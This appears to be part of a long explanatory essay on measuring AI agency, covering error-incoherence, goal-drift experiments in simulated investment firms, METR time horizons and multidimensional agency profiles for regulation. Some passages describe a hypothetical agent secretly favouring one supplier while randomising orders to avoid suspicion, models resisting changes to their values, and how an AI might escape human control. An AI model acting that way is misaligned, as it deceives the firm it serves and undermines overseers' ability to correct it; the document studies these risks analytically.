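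The survey recorded the impressions of 11 people, and its question about coherence combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain something's behaviour and how far the thing avoided undermining itself. A thermostat does well on both. A person with a job, three children and a garden has so many aims that a single utility function is hard to imagine, but may pursue them all without undermining any. Respondents may therefore have ranked intelligent beings lower on coherence because their goals are complicated.

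### Do varied errors mean that a model has no steady goal?

Hägele and colleagues argued that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents. In an example from their blog post, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. RobertM objected in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that error-incoherence has little to do with whether a system pursues a goal.

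One of RobertM's examples is a model with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth. Nearly all of its error is variance, but the error is so small that the model could still be extremely good at pursuing something harmful. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be much better than the reverse. If such a model pursued a goal that nobody had trained into it, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time.

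That reply assumes that bias corresponds to a wrong goal and variance to the lack of one, but neither has to be true. A chess program that looks six moves ahead will fall into the same seven-move trap in every game. Its error is all bias, but it comes from limited ability rather than a goal of losing. RobertM made this point about the small networks on the bowl-shaped surface, which were biased because they couldn't follow the path.

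Varied errors can also serve a steady goal. Suppose the firm's agent secretly favours one supplier and sends it one order in ten, chosen at random to avoid suspicion. The other nine go to the cheapest supplier. By the Brier score, the agent's error-incoherence is 0.9, although every error serves the same purpose. Sohl-Dickstein expects a scheming AI to show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That would be right if the schemer acted every time, or if the researchers measured the supplier's total income over a year instead of single orders.

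RobertM added that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the measure is undefined for a rock until somebody gives it an objective. If the objective is to roll uphill, the rock will fail in the same way every time, so its error-incoherence will be 0.

They also disagreed about model size. RobertM thought the results were mixed at best, noting that error-incoherence fell with size for four of the five groups of questions in one test of Google's Gemma 3 models. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the relationship is complicated, but said that greater intelligence doesn't consistently reduce error-incoherence, and that the effect of length is very reliable. Both claims fit the data. The evidence is stronger for the effect of length, but that effect concerns how failures vary and doesn't establish what the model was trying to do.

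After the criticism, the researchers replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in *The Hot Mess of AI*, though the conference abstract still uses the old term. The paper also describes a case in which bias would matter most. If developers reward the wrong thing, better training will reduce other errors but not the error caused by that reward. An agent rewarded for low invoice prices might learn to ignore delivery charges. As it got better at finding low invoice prices, it would more reliably choose suppliers that overcharge for delivery.

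### Goal drift

Both of these measures compare a model's results with a fixed target. Another way to test for steadiness is to give an agent a goal, push it towards a different one, and see whether its behaviour changes. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test in a simulated investment firm. The researchers told a model to manage a portfolio to maximise profits in some runs and to minimise carbon emissions in others. News reports and emails then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

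The drift score is how far pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. An agent that invests 80% that way when left alone and 60% under pressure has drifted by 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models drifted by 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was to cut emissions and by 0.51 to 0.93 if it was to make money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Emails that appealed to a model's helpfulness, for example by mentioning pension funds, caused more drift than blunt demands. A prompt that called the original goal the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

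In a harder test, the agent had to make money first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and switch to cutting them once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put its new money into the right companies in all 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, and only occasionally failed to sell enough of its old shares. In every model, keeping the wrong shares was more common than buying them.

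The agents probably drifted because they were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. To test whether the original instruction was simply too far back, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making rounds with one equally long message that repeated the same token, the unit of text a model reads. Most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agents' past replies with nonsense, the agents increasingly produced nonsense as the number of these examples grew.

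*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same kind of pressure, all of them kept almost perfectly to the profit goal for 30 rounds, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds before a newer model took over with access to the whole transcript. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Versions that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. When the weaker agent had spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the shares they had inherited.

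A person who took over a portfolio might do the same, assuming the last manager had a reason for buying those shares. Some of the drift may also have come from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly told the agent to also use the money tied up in existing shares. But the firm's paper-buying agent still faces this risk. If its old model had slipped into favouring one supplier, and the firm installed a better model with the same memory file, the new model might go on favouring that supplier.

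Resistance to drift isn't always what the user wants. In another test, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the system prompt to replace that goal with reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profit. Claude's reasoning version was much better at switching.

Menon and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first but were under pressure to put the sickest first. They found that the effect of an inherited transcript depended heavily on the setting. They also could not predict drift from how well a model obeyed its system prompt when a user contradicted it. Qwen3-235B, for example, did fairly well on that test but often drifted.

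Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, distinguishes an agent that loses its intention from one that keeps its intention but aims at the wrong object. When Arjmandi removed the store that held an agent's plan, the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step, but never by choosing the wrong target. This result is partly built into the experiment, because an agent can't follow a plan it never sees. The experiment was also very small, with at most three runs of each version on one game, and no agent completed a level. The distinction is still useful for choosing a fix, since better notes would help an agent that forgets its task but not one that misidentifies a supplier.

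### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish it in ten minutes.

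The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models were still improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially.

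The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the human times for the rest. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, a model with a measured horizon of 10 hours might have a true horizon of about 4 hours or 23 hours.

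Everyday work also differs from METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated how long a task models could complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's measurements were 33 times as long as the tasks models could handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such failures could reflect poor judgement or too little effort, and a success rate doesn't show which.

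Finishing longer tasks is good evidence of more sustained pursuit, because a long task offers more chances to go wrong. As a rough model, a ten-hour task can be treated as ten one-hour stages, where failing any stage means failing the task. To succeed half the time, an agent needs a probability of 0.5^(1/10), or about 93%, of getting through each stage. An agent with a one-hour horizon, which gets through each stage only half the time, would finish all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. Real agents can correct mistakes, but to do so they have to notice them and still remember the goal.

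This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' findings on long reasoning, because an agent can make far fewer errors than its predecessor while its remaining errors vary more between attempts, like those of the second paper-buying agent.

However, a long horizon isn't evidence that a system has goals of its own. In METR's tests, the testers set the task, and a model that does the equivalent of ten hours' work repairing a program would probably work just as long on breaking it if it were instructed to and its training allowed it. A chess program pursues checkmate through a game of 100 moves without any tendency to start another game. The drift experiments don't show that a system has goals of its own either, because the rival goals came from the prompt, the emails or the transcript.

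Better evidence would be an outcome that a model pursued under many different instructions, including instructions to stop. Arike and colleagues mention one possible case from earlier research, in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being instructed to. The firm could run a simple version of this test by cancelling an order while its agent is still comparing suppliers. If the agent stops, it was pursuing the goal only on the firm's behalf. If it keeps buying paper, it may want the paper for its own reasons, or it may just be continuing the pattern in its transcript, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when its prompt changed.

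## Whether one scale can describe AI systems

The tests so far rank systems differently. A thermostat, for example, scores higher than a person on consistency but lower on almost everything else. Using a single scale means assuming that any two systems are comparable, that different measures put them in the same order, and that a system with more of one ingredient of agency usually has more of the others. Shirt sizes rely on a similar assumption, since one number is enough for most people only because those with broad chests tend to have long arms. It doesn't work for anyone who has one without the other.

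### How weights decide the ranking

Suppose a tester gives two systems scores from 0 to 1 for planning, consistency and reach, meaning how much of the world a system can affect. One system gets 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The other is a weaker planner but is ahead on the rest, with 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. With equal weights, the weaker planner wins by 0.60 to 0.53. If the tester gives planning a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, the better planner gets

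0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.68,

and its rival gets only 0.56.

If consistency and reach share the remaining weight equally, the ranking of the two systems reverses when planning's weight passes 3/7 of the total, or about 43%. Further tests of the two systems would not show whether 43% is too much, because the right weights depend on what the tester wants to know.

The choice of scale for each measure can also affect the ranking. Suppose the planning score runs from tasks of one hour to tasks of 100 hours, and one system manages ten hours while another manages one. On a linear scale, the ten-hour system scores 9/99, or about 0.09, and the one-hour system scores 0. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts the same, the ten-hour system scores 0.5 and the other still scores 0. If the one-hour system leads by 0.3 on another measure with equal weight, it ranks higher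 overall when planning is scored on the linear scale, but lower when it is scored on the logarithmic one.

Decathlon organisers face this problem when they combine a jump measured in metres with a race measured in seconds. They use an agreed points table, which determines who gets the medal but not who is the better athlete.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes a comparison that needs no weights: one system has more agency than another if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on some. By this rule, neither of the tester's two systems has more agency than the other, and Dung accepts that the question of which system has more agency doesn't always have an answer.

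The more dimensions there are, the more often neither of two systems leads on all of them. If scores on n dimensions were unrelated and never tied, one of two randomly chosen systems would lead on every dimension with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1/4 for three dimensions and 1/16 for five. So a single scale is useful only to the extent that the scores rise and fall together.

### Profiles for different purposes

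Researchers choose different dimensions partly because they want profiles for different purposes. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) aims to anticipate the harm that algorithms might do. It assesses how far a system can reach a goal without being told how, how directly it affects the world, how strongly it acts as if it had a measurable objective, and how far ahead it plans. On the first dimension, a search engine ranks below a system that can produce a literature review given only the topic, because the search engine's user still has to choose and read the papers. Many factory robots run without an operator, so the paper calls them autonomous, but it says they lack agency because they affect only the product they are making.

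In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (affecting the surroundings), goal complexity and generality, so that regulators can match oversight to the kind of system. The four systems they graded are old by late-2026 standards, but their profiles clearly show the problem with describing AI systems on a single scale.

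| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

By Dung's rule, Claude has more agency than ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the car has more than AlphaGo. The other three pairs can't be ranked. For example, the car acts more independently than Claude and has larger physical effects, but it can only drive. Adding up the grades puts the car ahead of Claude by 14 to 13, while counting generality three times puts Claude ahead by 19 to 18. Unrelated grades would usually produce fewer than three ranked pairs out of six, but four hand-picked systems are weak evidence that the grades are related.

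The efficacy grade depends on how much a system can change and on whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly on physical things. A thermostat makes small changes to a physical room, so it gets a 3, the same grade as Claude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their method as a rough guide that may need adjusting for particular uses, and the thermostat's grade suggests that it does need adjusting.

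In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use a profile to decide what to leave out of an AI system. Their three "pillars of agency" are intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. They argue that an AI would need all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. If so, multiplying scores for the three pillars makes more sense than averaging them, because a system with scores of 1, 1 and 0 has a product of 0 but an average of 0.67.

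On this basis they propose a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals. As a second safeguard, it would be unable to do anything except give its estimates.

However, it is difficult to reduce any pillar to zero. Bengio and colleagues' example of someone with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move almost nothing but their eyes. Yet Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir in that condition by blinking. An AI that only answers questions can also affect the world through the people who read its answers. Bengio and colleagues recognise this risk and give the example of election forecasts that change the result.

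A profile can also give a strange ranking because of what it omits. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) grades systems on how they generate actions, represent the effects of those actions, and adapt. A robotic gripper scores the same as a language model on generating actions and higher on the other two, because it models what its movements will do and updates its settings after a failure. By Dung's rule, the gripper has more agency than the language model. But the grades leave out the range of tasks a system can do. The language model also gets credit only for correlations between prompts and responses, which would underrate an agent that edits a program, runs it and tries something else when it fails.

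Some disagreements between profiles are only about words. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, found "temporal coherence" in only one, but others discussed the same dependence on memory under different names. Profiles differ in substance on whether intelligence is part of agency. Bengio and colleagues include it, while Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, leave it out so that regulators could limit a system's agency without making it less intelligent. Boddy and Joseph measure how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its goals.

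The scope of a system's goals also matters when asking whether an AI might seize power. A system whose goals concern only stock levels in one warehouse has less reason to seek power than one with worldwide goals, even if both plan equally well.

### A chatbot, a coding agent and a person

Dung's profile covers animals and humans as well as AI, so it suits a comparison that includes people. The chatbot in this comparison only exchanges text with a user, while the coding agent can also edit files, run programs and keep notes.

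| Dimension | Chatbot | Coding agent | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Moderate: tries to help on many topics | High: tests its work and tries another repair if the test fails | High, though habit often takes over |
| Autonomy | Low: waits for each message | Moderate: needs an instruction to start, then works alone | High: starts things unprompted and learns throughout life |
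| Efficacy | Very low: somebody has to act on its text | Moderate: changes software directly, but not physical objects | High: acts on the physical world |
| Planning | Moderate: plans within an answer | High: carries out long series of connected steps | High: can plan years ahead |
| Intentionality (acting for reasons) | Unclear | Unclear | High: can reflect on reasons and reject them |

The machines' intentionality is unclear. For intentionality, Dung requires beliefs that a system can combine and revise, and suggests that the system must also be able to reflect on its reasons. Both machines can write down reasons and criticise them, but this doesn't show that the written reasons caused the machines' actions.

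On every dimension where a comparison is possible, the coding agent does at least as well as the chatbot, and the person does at least as well as the coding agent. The profile therefore puts these three in the same order as a single scale would, but this isn't true of all examples. Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome lack efficacy but score highly on everything else, so the profile ranks neither such a person nor the coding agent above the other.

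A thermostat also complicates the ranking. It turns on the boiler without a prompt and warms the room without human help, so it scores higher than the chatbot on efficacy and arguably on autonomy, but far lower on planning. It scores well on efficacy because Dung's measure depends on whether a human has to step in, rather than on how many things a system can change. A rock scores zero on every dimension, since Dung treats at least minimal goal-directedness as a condition for all the others.

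Under Dung's profile, a system counts as planning only if it has learned that some outcomes are useful as steps towards others. This oddly excludes traditional chess programs, whose makers wrote the search and scoring formula by hand, even though planning is what these programs do best.

### Is there one thing to measure?

Anyone who describes agency with a profile still assumes that its dimensions belong together. Philosophers call gold a natural kind because all gold has the same atomic structure, which explains its colour, its weight and why it doesn't rust. Jade is not one, because the name covers two different minerals that look alike. Agency may be more like jade. Animals sense, move, learn and seek things, probably because evolution favoured bodies that did all of these together. But engineers can build some abilities without others, as they did with chess programs that plan well but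 never learn.

The word "agent" also means different things in different fields. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports a tension between philosophy and computing, because AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has experiences or moral responsibility.

If agency isn't a natural kind, we can infer less about something from the fact that it is an agent. A chemist who knows that a metal is gold can predict its melting point, but knowing that a program pursues checkmate isn't enough to predict whether it will resist being switched off. We also have less reason to expect systems to approach the top of the scale as they improve, because the expected-utility maximiser may be one ideal among several rather than the one that every agent develops towards.

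This limits what a score can predict, but the score can still be useful. Gardeners find the word "weed" useful, though it doesn't name a natural kind either. Dung defends the five dimensions mainly on the grounds that they are useful, and leaves open whether they describe the true nature of agency.

### Agency spread over several systems

Suppose the firm divides its paper-buying between three programs. One forecasts demand six months ahead, another compares offers, and a third pays the chosen supplier. The forecasting program does all the planning but can't buy anything. An assessor who examines each program separately may conclude that none has much agency, although together they plan, choose and spend.

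Miehling and colleagues argue that testing single models underestimates what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, because new abilities can emerge when fairly simple agents interact with people, tools and each other. A system without goals can also become part of a larger system that has them. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, and have another program act on each answer.

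These examples are an argument against scoring only the parts. An assessor can still score the whole system once they have decided what it includes. But they can't get that score by averaging the scores of the parts, because the forecasting and payment programs can't spend money on a plan until somebody connects them.

### A difference in kind

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that language models have no autonomous agency, rather than a small amount of it. It applies conditions like those in *Defining Agency*. A bacterium dies if it stops feeding, so food is good for it whatever an observer thinks. A language model isn't the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and is only partly the source of its exchanges with the world. The paper calls ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks without having a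 purpose.

The argument that a model isn't the source of its exchanges is the weakest against current agents. The firm's agent could run on a timer, check the stock every morning and write to suppliers before anyone writes to it. The claim that a model isn't affected by its own activity also needs qualifying, because training can change a model based on its own outputs, and an agent's notes change as it works. But neither process keeps the system in existence the way feeding keeps a bacterium alive.

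The point about goals is harder to answer. Evolution and upbringing gave people many of their goals, so getting goals from elsewhere can't be enough to rule out agency. But a hungry person has something at stake in getting food, whereas the firm's agent suffers nothing if the paper runs out.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because the systems work within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". This description fits a chess program better than a language-model agent, which a user can give an aim its developers never thought of.

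If Barandiaran and Almendros are right, better planning and greater reach won't turn a language model into the kind of agent a bacterium is. But a system with no needs can still pursue an order effectively, which is what matters to a firm letting its agent spend £20,000.

### Agency as a social relation

Barandiaran and Almendros reject the idea that social convention can settle what language models are. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that people attribute agency to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social situations, and that no individual possesses it in any amount. Being an agent involves being answerable to others, who can praise or blame what you do, ask for your reasons, and hold you to duties.

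Timaite and Castelle therefore reject Chan and colleagues' talk of "increasing agency" and criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for relying on definitions from AI research. They examined six such definitions from the 1990s and found that only one included any part of accountability.

Timaite and Castelle's account explains some things that a score can't. In a study they cite, some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others didn't. Measuring a self-driving car's planning ability also won't settle whether the person at the wheel or the manufacturer is responsible for a crash. They also warn that companies could avoid blame by describing their products as agents that acted on their own.

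Chan and colleagues share this concern but reach a different conclusion. They argue that people remain responsible for what agentic systems do, just as an employer can be liable for hiring someone carelessly. In their view, denying that machines can have agency makes it harder to notice when people are giving up their own.

Timaite and Castelle are right that answerability is social, but we still need to measure what a system can do. How people regard the firm's agent doesn't by itself determine whether it will look for another supplier after the first one turns it down. Timaite and Castelle's own account also includes "flexibility", which covers the ability to control behaviour, design it for a purpose and foresee how others will react. They record only whether each definition includes these abilities, but the abilities come in degrees.

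### The case for keeping a scale

A rough ranking helps with prediction. Someone who knows only that a coding agent ranks above a chatbot can guess that it needs less supervision to finish a job and can do more damage if it goes wrong. This guess works because the coding agent is ahead on nearly everything. It would not work for Waymo's car and Claude, because the car is more independent but can do fewer kinds of task.

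Future agents may be easier to rank if training raises several ingredients of agency together. When developers reward a model for finishing long jobs in changing conditions, the model does better if it plans ahead, keeps to its goal and recovers from setbacks. Companies also have commercial reasons to put reasoning, memory and tools into the same product. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to increase both autonomy and goal complexity, and memory to increase goal complexity further.

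This argument is weaker for consistency. *Agency from a causal perspective* notes that more intelligence doesn't necessarily bring more coherence, and Hägele and colleagues found that errors varied more when models reasoned for longer. Training on questions and answers alone might also produce a very knowledgeable model that plans few actions. Even if planning, consistency and reach rise together in current commercial systems, they might not in a system with a different design, such as the Scientist AI. Researchers could test the claim by scoring successive models on each of the three separately and checking whether gains on one predict gains on the others.

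Another argument for a scale is that regulators can't set a limit without some way to tell which systems exceed it. Boddy and Joseph propose measuring agency from a model's internal activity and adjusting it with "agency sliders". Regulators could then set limits for each industry and an absolute ceiling for all systems, and insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. Boddy and Joseph haven't yet shown that the sliders work. Their examples also favour separate limits over a single one. They suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure could have low independence but high persistence, while a research assistant might benefit from more independence.

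An average would be a particularly poor basis for an upper limit. If regulators allowed averages of up to 0.55, the better planner in the tester's example would pass with 0.53 and the weaker one would fail with 0.60. A developer could also extend a system's reach and stay under the limit by making its choices less consistent, which is unlikely to make the system safer.

Regulators can avoid this by setting a threshold on each ingredient. For example, they could require an outside review of any system with grades of at least 4 for both autonomy and efficacy. Waymo's car would need a review, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wouldn't. This rule requires an order within each ingredient, but nobody has to decide how much autonomy is worth a given amount of efficacy. Engineers already use six levels of driving automation this way, and those levels are easy to rank because they describe only how much of the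 driving a human still has to do.

### Choosing a profile, a threshold or a number

Thresholds suit decisions with two possible answers, such as whether to release a system or require a review. A single number works best when everyone agrees on what it should predict. An insurer, for example, mainly wants to know its expected payouts.

Suppose the firm's agent has a 1% chance each year of placing a ruinous order if someone checks its work, and a 5% chance if nobody does. Such an order would cost the firm the agent's whole spending limit. The expected losses per year are then:

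| | Limit of £1,000 | Limit of £20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone checks | £10 | £200 |
| Nobody checks | £50 | £1,000 |

Starting from the safest arrangement, removing the checks adds £40 and raising the limit adds £190, but doing both adds £990. Adding fixed weights for independence and reach could not produce all four figures. The insurer should therefore estimate the loss directly, without first calculating an agency score. It can correct this estimate by comparing it with the claims it receives, which it could not do with a general score.

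The firm needs a profile because it has to decide what to change. Making the agent a worse planner might reduce the risk, but it would also make the agent worse at its job. Adding checks would not affect its planning, and the table shows when they are worth paying for. The checks save £800 a year if the agent can spend £20,000, but only £40 if it can spend £1,000.
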